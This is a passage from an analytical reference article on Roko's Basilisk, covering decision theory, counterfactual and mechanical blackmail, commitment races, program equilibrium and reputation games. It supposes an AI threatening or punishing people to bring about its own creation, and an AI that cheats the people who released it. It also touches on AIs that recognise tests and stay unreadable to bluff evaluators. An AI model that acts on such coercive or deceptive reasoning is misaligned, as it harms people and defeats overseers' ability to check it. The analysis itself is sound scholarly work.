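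But a logical AI would not automatically punish people. It would benefit most if people believed the threat and it did not have to spend resources carrying it out. Yudkowsky compares this to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma after persuading the other player to cooperate. Bob cannot bluff successfully, because Alice has his code and would foresee it. An AI whose code nobody had read could bluff quite safely. If people's fear depends only on the story they have heard, a punishing AI and a bluffing AI are equally likely to exist. With pT and pN both at 0.1, the punishing policy is worth −0.1, so it is the wrong choice under updateless decision theory as well as causal decision theory.

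A logical decision theory therefore supports carrying out the threat only to the extent that people's predictions depend on what the AI would actually do. In the Alice and Bob story, the prediction depends entirely on this because Alice has the code, but someone thinking about an AI that nobody has designed yet has no code to read.

### A causal AI that might be inside a prediction

Even a causal decision theorist can reach the same conclusion if the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating the player. The player then can't be sure whether they are real or simulated. Taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the opaque box if they are the simulation, and loses them $1,000 if they are real. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, for a player who gives each possibility a probability of one half, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

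A less accurate predictor makes the player less likely to be a simulation. A predictor that is right 75% of the time can be modelled as one that flips a coin. On tails it simulates the player and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. On heads it runs no simulation and decides at random whether to fill the box. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities in such cases, and one method gives the player a 1/4 chance of being the simulation while another gives 1/3. Either chance is easily enough to make one-boxing the better choice.

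Cooper and colleagues extend this idea to much more complicated predictors. They prove that the best policy *ex ante* can be rational under causal decision theory if the agent has suitable beliefs about who and where it is, and if the prediction varies smoothly with the agent's policy. Other policies may also be rational under the theory, and the approach can fail when a small change in the agent's policy makes the prediction jump.

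Under a logical decision theory, Bob counts both the effect on the prediction and the downside of punishing, since one decision settles both. The causal agent instead supposes that it is either inside the prediction or in the real world, and it has to guess which, because it can affect only the one it is in.

In the Basilisk case, an AI about to leave a non-helper unpunished might wonder whether it is only a model of the AI in the mind of someone still deciding whether to help. If it is, choosing to punish could frighten that person into helping. Suppose, generously, that frightening this one person would raise the real AI's chance of existing by the full 0.001. That is worth 1,000 to the simulated AI, assuming it cares whether the real one comes to exist. If the AI is real, punishing leaves it worse off by 1. It should therefore punish if it thinks there is more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance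 that it is inside somebody's prediction.

That threshold is low, so it matters whether a person imagining a superintelligence is simulating it at all. In almost every case they are not. Cooper and colleagues allow that an agent might identify with a prediction that is not a literal simulation, but their reason is that the prediction will match what the agent does. A frightened reader who pictures a vengeful machine has decided in advance that it punishes people, without working through its reasoning, and would picture the same thing even if the real AI were going to be merciful. Similarly, when the coin lands heads, the predictor fills the box without consulting any model of the player.

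An AI would also have direct evidence that it was not a figure in someone's imagination. It could prove difficult theorems or search millions of records about the people it was thinking of punishing, which no human mind could do while imagining it. A causal AI would have to take more seriously the possibility that it was only a simulation if a powerful computer had run a detailed model of it before it existed. But anyone able to build that model would already know how to build something very close to the AI itself.

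## The case that refusing to comply removes the reason to threaten

In section three, Bob's punishing code was worth 1,000 to him if Alice would give in, and it lost him 1 if she never would. So if she would refuse whatever he threatened, and Bob can work that out, he does better with code that leaves her alone. The same reasoning applies to an AI and everyone who has heard the Basilisk argument. If they would all refuse, a punishing policy does not make the AI any more likely to exist. The AI would only expect to lose by punishing them, by 0.1 on section three's figures, so an AI that predicts refusal has no reason to adopt the policy.

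Unlike the argument from waste, this one works even against an AI that judges its policies from a standpoint before its creation. It implies that f in the target's inequality, the chance that an existing AI follows through, falls as people become less willing to help.

Yudkowsky gave this reply in 2010, in his angry comment under Roko's post. He thought there was an obvious equilibrium in which people "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". In an acausal trade, two sides have no contact, but each does its part because it predicts that the other will. Yudkowsky admitted nobody had yet proved the result formally.

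### Three blackmail problems

The virus in section one comes from a problem that Soares and Fallenstein call counterfactual blackmail. The researcher has the AI system's source code and can predict perfectly whether it will pay. Because the virus would also hurt the researcher, the researcher releases it only when quite sure of being paid. Once the virus is out, a system that follows causal decision theory pays because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but would not release it against a system that would refuse. A causal system can recognise this advantage in advance, and would pay for a way to bind itself before anyone obtained its code. A system that follows a version of the theory that selects whole policies also refuses.

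In retro blackmail, the system can rewrite itself after the researcher has obtained its original code. The researcher knows this and has to predict from that code whether the system will do so. A causal system won't rewrite itself to refuse, even though that seems the obvious thing to do. It reasons that the researcher is studying a copy, and that nothing it does now can change what the copy would do. If the copy would pay, the virus is coming anyway, and a system that has bound itself to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calculates that such a system might even give up $49 million to avoid the modification. Selecting whole policies does not help, because the causal system still treats the copy's behaviour as independent of its own.

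An updateless system treats its own choice and the copy's as the output of one algorithm. If it refuses, so does the copy, and the researcher never releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein sketch a procedure that reaches this answer. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst (0, −100 and −150, in millions of dollars) and first looks for a proof that some policy leads to 0. Refusing provably does, so the procedure selects it. Paying does not lead to 0 because the researcher releases the virus if the system would pay.

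*Functional Decision Theory* describes a similar case, called mechanical blackmail, with smaller demands. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her target $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program to publish it, and once the program starts, only a payment of $1,000 within 24 hours can stop it. She predicts the target perfectly and starts the program only if she expects to be paid. She therefore blackmails targets who follow causal or evidential decision theory, because they pay, but not those who follow functional decision theory, because they would refuse even after receiving a blackmail letter.

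Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing then loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while paying loses $1,000 every time, so the target should still refuse. If the chance of error were 0.11%, refusing would lose $1,100 on average and the target should pay. (They print 0.011%, evidently a slip, since the two policies break even at 0.1%.)

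Functional decision theory therefore does not recommend refusing every threat. Refusing is the better policy only if the threatener's error rate is lower than the demand divided by the harm. Section one's example used the same ratio. If the punishment there were a thousand times worse, the AI would have to mistake fewer than one in a million refusers for people who would give in. Someone who can make the punishment as large as they like can therefore still use Pascal's mugging by relying on the AI's mistakes.

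### When the demand has already arrived

Many philosophers think it is absurd to refuse once the blackmailer has acted. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks you to imagine that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and that a blackmailer will keep it secret for $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. A person known to refuse would probably never have received the demand, but you already have, so you can no longer avoid it.

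The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one, and she wrote you a note explaining this. If she had expected you to take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory tells you to take the left box, because people with that policy almost always save $100. MacAskill objects that you can see the bomb, so you know that taking the left box will kill you.

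Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He also says that which theory makes people better off depends on whom you count, since people who pay do better among those already facing a blackmail demand, but people who would refuse receive fewer demands overall. An engineer designing an agent would care about the second comparison, but Schwarz does not think that settles which choice is rational. A similar disagreement appears in *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, where one writer says that decision theory is about which choices are wise, not which dispositions are desirable, and another replies that this wins the argument by definition. Some philosophers defend functional decision theory in academic journals. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe a case where they think the best act is one that causal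 reasoning would always rank below an alternative.

The objection is weaker against someone who refuses to help Roko's AI. No demand has arrived, and nobody knows whether an AI that punishes people for not helping will ever exist, so refusing does not mean accepting a certain loss. The objection would apply to someone who was convinced that a punishing AI was coming whatever people did.

If Schwarz is right, though, the AI has no reason to punish either. In another of his examples, which is close to the AI's situation, you know that having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to think your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against children, you would probably not exist, so it recommends having them. Schwarz finds this bizarre, since you already exist. An AI that punishes people in order to have been created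 makes the same kind of sacrifice. Anyone who rejects refusal because it ignores what has already happened should also reject the reasoning that makes a logical AI follow through on its threat.

People can also refuse without following an unusual decision theory. Schwarz notes that someone proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to giving in will refuse under causal decision theory. A blackmailer who can predict this has as little reason to threaten them as to threaten a follower of functional decision theory. If enough people would rather suffer than help a torturer, the AI would get nothing from them, whatever decision theory they followed.

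### Which side commits first

The threatener can commit itself too. An AI might adopt a policy of punishing refusers even if it expected everyone to refuse, in the hope that people would foresee this and give in. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when both sides think this way. Agents who choose only by consequences will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and will themselves give in to a credible threat, so each gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. If both do so without seeing the other do it, they crash.

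These races depend on the order in which agents learn about each other, which can differ from the order in which they act. People make their choices long before the AI exists, but someone who imagines the AI's threat in detail before deciding how to respond has in effect let the AI commit first. The advantage can even go to the party that is worse at predicting. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because a dollar is better than nothing.

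DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident. In particular, refusal is not guaranteed to be the equilibrium. A small game with Alice and Bob, original to this reference, shows why. Suppose Alice loses 1,000 if she gives the gift and 1,000,000 if she is punished.

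| | Alice gives in if she foresees punishment | Alice always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Bob punishes refusal | Bob +1,000, Alice −1,000 | Bob −1, Alice −1,000,000 |
| Bob never punishes | Bob 0, Alice 0 | Bob 0, Alice 0 |

If Bob never punishes and Alice always refuses, neither can gain by changing policy alone. The same is true if Bob punishes refusal and Alice gives in, but this second outcome is more stable because either of them would lose by switching. In the first outcome, Alice loses nothing by becoming someone who would give in, and once she does, Bob gains by threatening her. If both commit to their tougher policies, they end up in the upper right cell.

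Someone who relies on refusal therefore has to explain why people would end up refusing rather than giving in. In Roko's version, the size of the demand is a fairly good explanation, since most people would refuse it before thinking about decision theory. This explanation would be weaker for a milder demand.

Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, and writers still disagree about how serious they are. The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) claimed that an agent could easily resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days its writer reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution can stop a small clash between two sides' commitments from turning into a disaster. In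 April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, cited Kokotajlo's post in a research agenda on ways to change a conflict so that no party ends up worse off.

### The $6 demand

Yudkowsky has proposed a way to resist unfair demands without making every disagreement a disaster. Suppose two people can share $10 only if they agree on a split. You think $5 each is fair, but the other person demands $6. Always accepting such demands encourages people to ask for more, but always refusing means you both get nothing whenever you disagree slightly about what is fair.

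His answer is to accept with slightly less than 5/6 probability. The other person then averages slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so demanding $6 earns them less than asking for a fair share. You would accept a demand for $9 with slightly less than 5/9 probability. Against someone who insists on $6, you average only about $4 × 5/6 = $3.33 instead of the $4 you would get by always accepting, but nobody who knows your policy has a reason to insist.

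Yudkowsky's rule helps when two parties sincerely disagree about fairness. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs, each committed to punishing bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and when they meet years later they go to war. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose they have $10 to share and one of them has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each, but Kalai–Smorodinsky gives that party $3.33 and the other $6.67. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an AI that believed in the Nash split would accept a demand for $6.67 slightly less than 75% of the time. The deal would fail about one time in four, which is wasteful but much better than a war.

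Under the rule, Alice has to refuse Bob's threat almost every time. Bob would get nothing from her without the threat, so she has to make the threat worth less than nothing to him. By section three's calculation, she must give in with a probability below 1 in 1,001. The limit is this low because Bob risks so little by punishing.

### What one person's refusal can do

An AI choosing a general policy would consider how people respond overall, which one person's resolve hardly affects. In section three, fear of punishment raised the AI's chance of existing from 0.100 to 0.101. Suppose that 10,000 frightened donors contributed equally to this increase, and that punishing the people who refused still reduced the AI's payoff by 1. If one donor decides to refuse, the value of the policy falls from about 999.9 to about 999.8. The AI would still adopt the policy and punish that donor. The policy would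 have no net value only when a single donor was left.

A follower of functional decision theory might reply that their choice is also the choice of everyone who reasons the same way. That gives them more influence, but probably not enough. If 100 of the 10,000 donors reasoned alike and all refused, the policy would still be worth about 989.9. Other people give or withhold money out of fear, out of generosity or because they never took the argument seriously, so their choices have little connection with one person's reasoning about blackmail.

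Refusal would protect an individual much better if the AI set a separate policy for each person, because it would then have no reason to threaten anyone it expected to refuse. But the AI would need to know how each person would respond to a threat, not just how people respond on average.

### Telling a threat from a trade

Someone who refused every conditional proposal would miss out on useful agreements, including Gauthier's exchange of help with the harvest. Following Yudkowsky's advice to accept trades and ignore blackmail therefore requires a way to tell them apart. A natural test is to compare the proposal with what would have happened if the other party had never tried to influence you. A trade offers you something better than that, while a threat makes you worse off unless you comply. By this test Roko's AI is making a threat, because the people it punishes would have been better off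 if it had ignored them.

It is hard to tell a threat from a trade because the answer depends on what the outcome is compared with. Imagine an AI that gives long, healthy lives to everyone who helped create it and nothing to anyone else. The AI is offering a trade if the alternative is a world without it, since those who did not help have lost nothing. But if the alternative is a benevolent AI that would have helped everyone, the first AI is threatening to withhold something they would otherwise have received. Timing causes a similar problem. Before the researcher releases the virus, the demand for $100 million is plainly blackmail. Afterwards, paying to have it switched off leaves both parties better off than letting it run, as a good trade would.

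A formal definition would have to specify what would have happened if the other party's decision procedure had produced a different output. Logical decision theories depend on such suppositions, but nobody has a satisfactory account of them. If a program always outputs "Low", then supposing that it outputs "High" contradicts a provable fact, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein show that, for this reason, their proof-based procedure can wrongly rank an impossible choice as best when it evaluates such a program. Schwarz raises the same problem for functional decision theory and adds that there are no good models for reasoning from impossible suppositions.

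Without an agreed definition, each side must use its own idea of what counts as a threat. A benevolent AI might sincerely consider its demand for help fair, given the lives it would save. It might then see people who refused as the ones making the unfair demand.

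## What people can know about an AI that does not yet exist

Whether a demand from Roko's AI is a threat or an offer, people can respond only to their own estimate of f, the chance that the AI would follow through if it existed. As section three showed, a policy of punishing helps the AI only if people would have estimated f differently had the AI's policy been different.

Newcomb's problem depends on the same condition. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a being called Omicron who sets out the usual two boxes and says only that it has already decided whether to fill the first one. Omicron has not tried to predict the player, so an agent that follows a logical decision theory takes both boxes.

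People's expectations need to track the AI's policy only weakly for punishment to be worthwhile to the AI. Newcomb's predictor, similarly, has to be right only a little more than half the time. The following calculation for the Basilisk is similar to the one for Newcomb's predictor and is original to this reference. Let t be the difference that the AI's real policy makes to the chance that people expect punishment, so that t is 1 if people can read the policy perfectly and 0 if they are only guessing. On section three's figures, a punishing policy gains the AI 1,000 × t, while the expected loss from punishing is about 0.1, so the policy is worthwhile once t exceeds 1 in 10,000. A defender of the Basilisk argument could say that any thoughtful person's guess is at least that much better than chance.

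### Why people who cannot check should expect a bluff

The same figures show what the AI would like people to believe. Its payoffs here are relative to those of an AI that nobody fears and that punishes nobody:

| | People expect punishment | People expect none |
|---|---|---|
| AI punishes refusers | +999.9 | −0.1 |
| AI punishes nobody | +1,000 | 0 |

In both columns the AI does slightly better by punishing nobody. Choosing to punish cannot move people from the right-hand column to the left, because they cannot see what the AI chooses. Anyone who works this out will expect the AI not to carry out the threat, at least if it cares about what it loses by punishing.

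*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about games in which each player submits a computer program to act for it, and each program gets only partial information about the other. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. When both players can do this, the partial information has no effect on the stable outcomes, which are exactly those of the original game without programs.

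The AI's ability to punish is enough for the Basilisk. People cannot tell a punishing design from a harmless one, so they cannot base their decision to help on which one they will get. The equilibrium from section two, in which everyone complies and the AI never has to punish, holds only if nobody refuses.

Testing an AI before its release would not solve the problem. Duclaux and colleagues point out that someone who has seen only how a program behaves on test inputs cannot rule out that it behaves differently on others. This worry already arises with AI systems that recognise when they are being tested. An AI would punish people for what they did before it existed only once it was securely in power, a situation testers would find hard to fake.

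Yudkowsky wrote in the 2014 Reddit thread that people would need very strong knowledge of the AI to rule out a bluff, and that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying to be. In his angry comment of 2010, he had told Roko that only thinking about superintelligences in sufficient detail could give them a motive to carry out a threat, though he wasn't sure he knew the sufficient detail himself. If he was right, learning more about the AI makes a person easier to threaten, so someone who is worried has a good reason not to learn more.

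### Guesses about a distant AI

Soares reached a similar conclusion about trade. He imagines that people have locked up an AI whose only goal is paperclips, and that they will release it in return for half the universe. (He thinks a real AI would manipulate them, but sets that aside.) They look through its code without fully understanding it and guess that it has a 50% chance of keeping the bargain. On average that is worth a quarter of the universe, which sounds better than what the next AI would give them, so they let it out.

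When the AI later considers whether to keep its bargain with the people who released it, it can see that they were guessing, and that they would have made the same guess about a similar-looking AI that meant to cheat them. Keeping the bargain would gain it nothing, so the AI breaks it and turns everything into paperclips.

The argument applies equally to punishment. A frightened reader in 2010 might have put the chance of punishment at 5%, but would have given the same estimate whether the eventual AI turned out to be vengeful or merciful. That reader also had less evidence than the people in Soares's story, who have some code to look at.

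Soares considers the reply that a guess need only be slightly better than chance. Suppose people ask for a single star system, roughly 10⁻²⁴ of what the AI could reach. To refuse so small a request, the AI would have to be extremely sure that they had not seen through it, and Soares thinks it could be. He accepts that people may well be better than chance at telling trustworthy AIs from treacherous ones, but this AI needs to know whether these particular people would have acted differently if its own code had been different. Anyone who had really worked out what its code would do would leave traces, and a superintelligence could look for them, even by scanning brains. He estimates that the AI would need about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence.

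This weakens the defence based on the threshold of 1 in 10,000. An AI that judges its policy from before its creation could choose to punish only those refusers whose beliefs depended on what it would do. This policy would frighten the same people without using any resources to punish the others. People who had only guessed would therefore be safe even from an AI that followed updateless decision theory.

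People could predict an AI without seeing its code if reason alone settled what a superintelligence should do to those who had refused to help create it. Anyone who reasoned correctly would then reach the same conclusion as the AI. Roko had something like this in mind when he suggested that the AI would single out people who had considered his argument. But what the AI should do depends on how many people can predict it. If nearly everyone is guessing, punishing them is pointless, and people can work that out without seeing the code. Philosophers who have spent years on such problems also disagree, so someone who concludes that the AI must punish has little reason to think that it would reason the same way.

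### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can have enough information about each other for this kind of prediction to work. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs that read each other's source code before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) explains the idea with a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. A program called IsMeBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies of IsMeBot cooperate and get 2 each. If one player instead submits a program that always defects, the code no longer matches, so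 IsMeBot defects too and that player gets only 1. Neither player gains by switching programs, and both do better than players who cannot read each other's code.

This arrangement is easy to break. If one player adds an irrelevant comment to the code, or writes the same program in another language, the two programs defect against each other.

Critch's own FairBot is more robust. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though both searches seem bound to fail because each copy's cooperation depends on the other's. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and none of them initially gave the right answer with a valid argument.

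Two copies of FairBot do cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", then it can also prove the claim itself. Here the claim is that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If a short enough proof of the claim exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the claim true. The proof system can prove this from FairBot's code, so it can also prove the claim, and both programs find the proof. Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, so Critch had to prove a version that does. His result also covers differently written programs, as long as each cooperates when it can prove that the other will.

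In the same way, a program could prove that another program would punish it for refusing, and so give in. But a threatener that could read its target's code would leave the target alone if the code showed that it would refuse, as in section four.

Critch assumes that each program can read the other's code, that the proof system never proves anything false, and that each program can search for a proof for long enough, with a limit that rises with the length of the opponent's code. FairBot benefits from its decision to cooperate before making it, because its opponent can already read the code that will produce that decision. The assumption about readable code fails between people today and Roko's AI, because nobody has written that AI's code.

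Even having an AI's code might not be enough to predict what it would do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If CUPOD can search only for proofs of up to 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. A person with the complete code of a superintelligence would probably be more like the 10-character version, too limited to work out what the superintelligence would do.

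The outcome then depends on what someone does when they can prove nothing. DUPOC, which works like FairBot, defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. CUPOD cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues show that when the two meet, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, which gives CUPOD the worst possible result. A person who resolved to help any AI unless they could prove that it was bluffing would be just as easy to exploit, and an AI would have good reason to stay unreadable. A bluff would not work on someone who helps only if they can prove that the AI would punish a refusal.

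Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that have some information about their opponents but not their exact code. One of these programs is given a probability for each possible opponent, and cooperates if the total probability of the cooperative ones reaches a threshold. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. But a program that acts on probabilities loses DUPOC's guarantee against exploitation, because the real opponent may not be one of the cooperative programs counted toward the threshold. Someone who uses the target's inequality to decide whether to help an AI is also acting on probabilities, and can be fooled in the same way.

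### Disclosing private information

Two agents that can read each other's strategies may still not know how strong the other is, or how much it wants what they are fighting over. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, point out that earlier work on program equilibrium neglected this problem. They let each agent disclose private information only if certain conditions are met. For example, an AI might reveal how well armed it was only to a rival whose program would not use the information against it.

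DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, agents with this device can reach outcomes without a mediator that are efficient even when everything both sides had kept private is taken into account, meaning that no change would help one side without hurting the other. A version for actual programs comes close to the same result, in that no agent can expect to gain more than a small amount by switching programs.

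A threatener could use such a device to prove that it was the type that punishes. But both agents would have to exist, read each other's programs and exchange information that the other can trust. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents' ways of making commitments may be incompatible. Roko's AI has a worse problem, because it cannot disclose anything to people who choose before it exists. They can leave records for it to find, but the threat requires information from the AI to reach them.

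Soares adds that anyone who could verify that a dangerous AI would keep a bargain could more easily build an AI that treated people well without a bargain. The same is true of anyone who could verify that a design would torture non-helpers.

### When doubt helps the threatener

So far, people's ignorance has worked against the AI, but in other circumstances it can make punishment worthwhile. The chain store in section two could not frighten its competitors because they knew exactly what it would lose by fighting. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) instead assume that the competitors slightly suspect the store of enjoying price wars. A store that does not enjoy them can then gain by acting as if it did.

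This two-round example uses their model with payoffs chosen for simplicity. A threatener replaces the store and makes a demand of two people in turn. The second person sees what happened to the first.

| What happens | Person gets | Ordinary threatener gets |
|---|---|---|
| Person complies | 0 | 2 |
| Person refuses, threatener does nothing | 0.5 | 0 |
| Person refuses, threatener punishes | −0.5 | −1 |

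Both people think there is a 10% chance that the threatener is tough, meaning it likes punishing and always does it. Backward induction starts with the second person. An ordinary threatener will not punish this person, because there is nobody left whose decision the punishment could influence. The second person should therefore refuse unless the chance that the threatener is tough is above 50%.

Now suppose the first person refuses. If ordinary threateners never punished this refusal, a punishment would prove that the threatener was tough, and the second person would comply. An ordinary threatener could then gain 2 by giving up 1 to punish. But if ordinary threateners always punished it, the second person would still see only a 10% chance of toughness after a punishment and would refuse, so the threatener would have lost 1 for no benefit.

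In equilibrium, an ordinary threatener punishes the first person one time in nine. Out of 100 threateners, all 10 tough ones and 10 of the 90 ordinary ones punish. A second person who sees a punishment therefore thinks the threatener is equally likely to be tough or ordinary. This makes them indifferent between complying and refusing, and in equilibrium they comply half the time. An ordinary threatener who punishes can expect to gain 0.5 × 2 = 1 from the second person, which equals the loss from punishing.

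The first person faces a 20% chance of punishment, twice the chance that the threatener is tough. Refusing is still worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the first person refuses. If the chance that the threatener is tough were 30%, an ordinary threatener would punish three times in seven, the total chance of punishment would be 60%, and the first person would comply. In a game with only one round, the person would still refuse at 30%.

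With more rounds, early punishment more than breaks even. Each extra round halves the suspicion needed to make people comply. With ten rounds left, people comply if they see more than a 1 in 1,024 chance that the threatener is tough. Kreps and Wilson find that a one-in-a-thousand suspicion deters people when more than ten rounds remain, because to protect its reputation even an ordinary threatener would be certain to punish a refusal. This requires the threatener to care about the future. With the payoffs above, an ordinary threatener that valued each round at less than a third of the one before would not punish even the first refusal.

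*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) gets a similar result for a store that usually loses money by fighting. Its competitors suspect that it may follow a fixed rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. As that suspicion shrinks towards zero, so does the chance that the store fights, but the chance that it deters competitors does not. So a threatener can profit from a reputation for punishing while hardly ever punishing anyone.

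The store can still gain by fighting even if all its competitors know that it is an ordinary store, as long as they are not sure that the others know it. Kreps and Wilson credit this observation to Milgrom.

### Who would be watching

In these models, early punishment benefits the punisher because later targets see it. Roko's AI has no later targets for its original demand, as noted in section two. People in 2010 could have suspected that a future AI would be a tough type, but an ordinary AI cannot strengthen that suspicion by punishing people later.

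Once it exists, an AI with no rivals is like the threatener facing the second person. People would still be alive to see what it did, but if it could control them directly, it would have little use for their fear. The remaining audience might be alien civilisations. Soares considers whether an AI would treat humans well so that aliens would trade with it, and doubts that aliens would offer enough to make it give up half the universe. Torturing people to impress aliens would take far fewer resources than that. But if the AI punished people to whom it had never sent a demand, aliens would learn little about how it dealt with broken agreements. It could also forge records of the torture instead of carrying it out.

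An AI that still needs people, or still competes with other AIs, has an audience. Suppose it wants more computing power and can hurt people who refuse to supply it. People cannot see its type, they will hear what happened to those who refused earlier, and they expect more demands. This is close to Kreps and Wilson's model, so an AI that did not enjoy punishing might do it anyway. It might also punish people who had refused to help before it existed, to show everyone else that it remembers. Causal reasoning alone would then put f above zero, because the AI would benefit from future compliance.

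Even so, punishing people who had refused the AI's current demands would usually deter others better, for the reason given in section two. The people it hoped to deter would also need good evidence that it was committed to punishing. In one variant of the chain-store game, the store can commit to fighting, but competitors observe the commitment imperfectly. A rational store still never fights, as in Selten's paradox.

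The audience may also have a reputation to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the store faces the same competitor repeatedly and suspects that this competitor would rather enter and fight than stay out. Both sides then have a reason to look tough, and as in the game of Chicken, each keeps accepting losses in the hope that the other will give in first. An AI that still needed people's help might be weak enough for them to shut down, and if it began by torturing those who had refused to help, the others would have a strong reason to try.

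## A threat from an AI that exists only if people build it

An AI that wants more computing power needs people to supply it. Roko's AI needs people even more, because it will never exist without their help. As section one noted, humanity as a whole could protect itself by refusing to build it, but an individual can't, and has to guess what everyone else will do.

### The simple calculation

The blog post *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* (2025) sets out one person's choice in its simplest form. Let p be the chance that the AI comes to exist, c the cost of helping, R the reward for helpers and P the punishment for everyone else. A helper's expected payoff is p × R − c and a non-helper's is −p × P, so helping is better when p × (R + P) > c. Without a reward, the condition is p × P > c. In that case, if c is 1 and P is 10, helping is better when p is above 10%.

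This is the target's inequality with f and d set to 1 and e set to 0, which means the AI is certain to follow through, catches every non-helper and never punishes a helper by mistake. The calculation also uses the same p for both choices, although the AI's chance of existing depends on who helps. If helpers are safe, the relevant probability is p0, the chance that the AI exists without this person's help, so the threat is strongest for people whose help makes no difference.

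The post adds that the more people believe the AI is inevitable, the more of them will help and the more likely it becomes. But then p depends on what people expect of one another, so it is not a fixed number that each person can know before deciding.

### A hundred people and a threshold of sixty

Imagine 100 people who will bring the AI into existence if at least 60 of them help. They all decide at the same time. Helping costs 1, the punishment costs 10, and the AI is certain to punish everyone who refused and nobody else. One person's results depend on how many of the other 99 help:

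| | 59 or fewer others help | 60 or more others help |
|---|---|---|
| Person helps | −1 | −1 |
| Person refuses | 0 | −10 |

If everyone refuses, they all get 0, and anyone who switched to helping would lose 1. If everyone helps, they all lose 1, and anyone who switched to refusing would lose 10, because the other 99 are more than enough to build the AI. Both outcomes are stable, but universal refusal is better for everyone. No split between helpers and refusers is stable. When more than 60 help, any refuser would lose 1 instead of 10 by switching to helping. When 60 or fewer help, any helper could avoid losing 1 by withdrawing, because the remaining helpers would be too few to build the AI.

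This game gives more reason for hope than the prisoner's dilemma in section one. Helping benefits a person only if enough others help, so someone who trusts the others to refuse loses nothing by refusing too.

That trust has to be strong, however, because a person who sees more than a 10% chance that at least 60 others will help does better by helping. If the others decide independently, the risk reaches that level when each is about 54% likely to help. If a single helper could build the AI, each would need to be only about 0.11% likely to help. It therefore takes less fear to make refusing look dangerous when the AI is easier to build.

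### How private doubts can settle the outcome

The threshold game has two stable outcomes, and nothing in it determines which one will happen. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) surveys models that often can determine the outcome. In a global game, players are slightly unsure about a fact that affects everyone's payoffs, and each has a private estimate of it.

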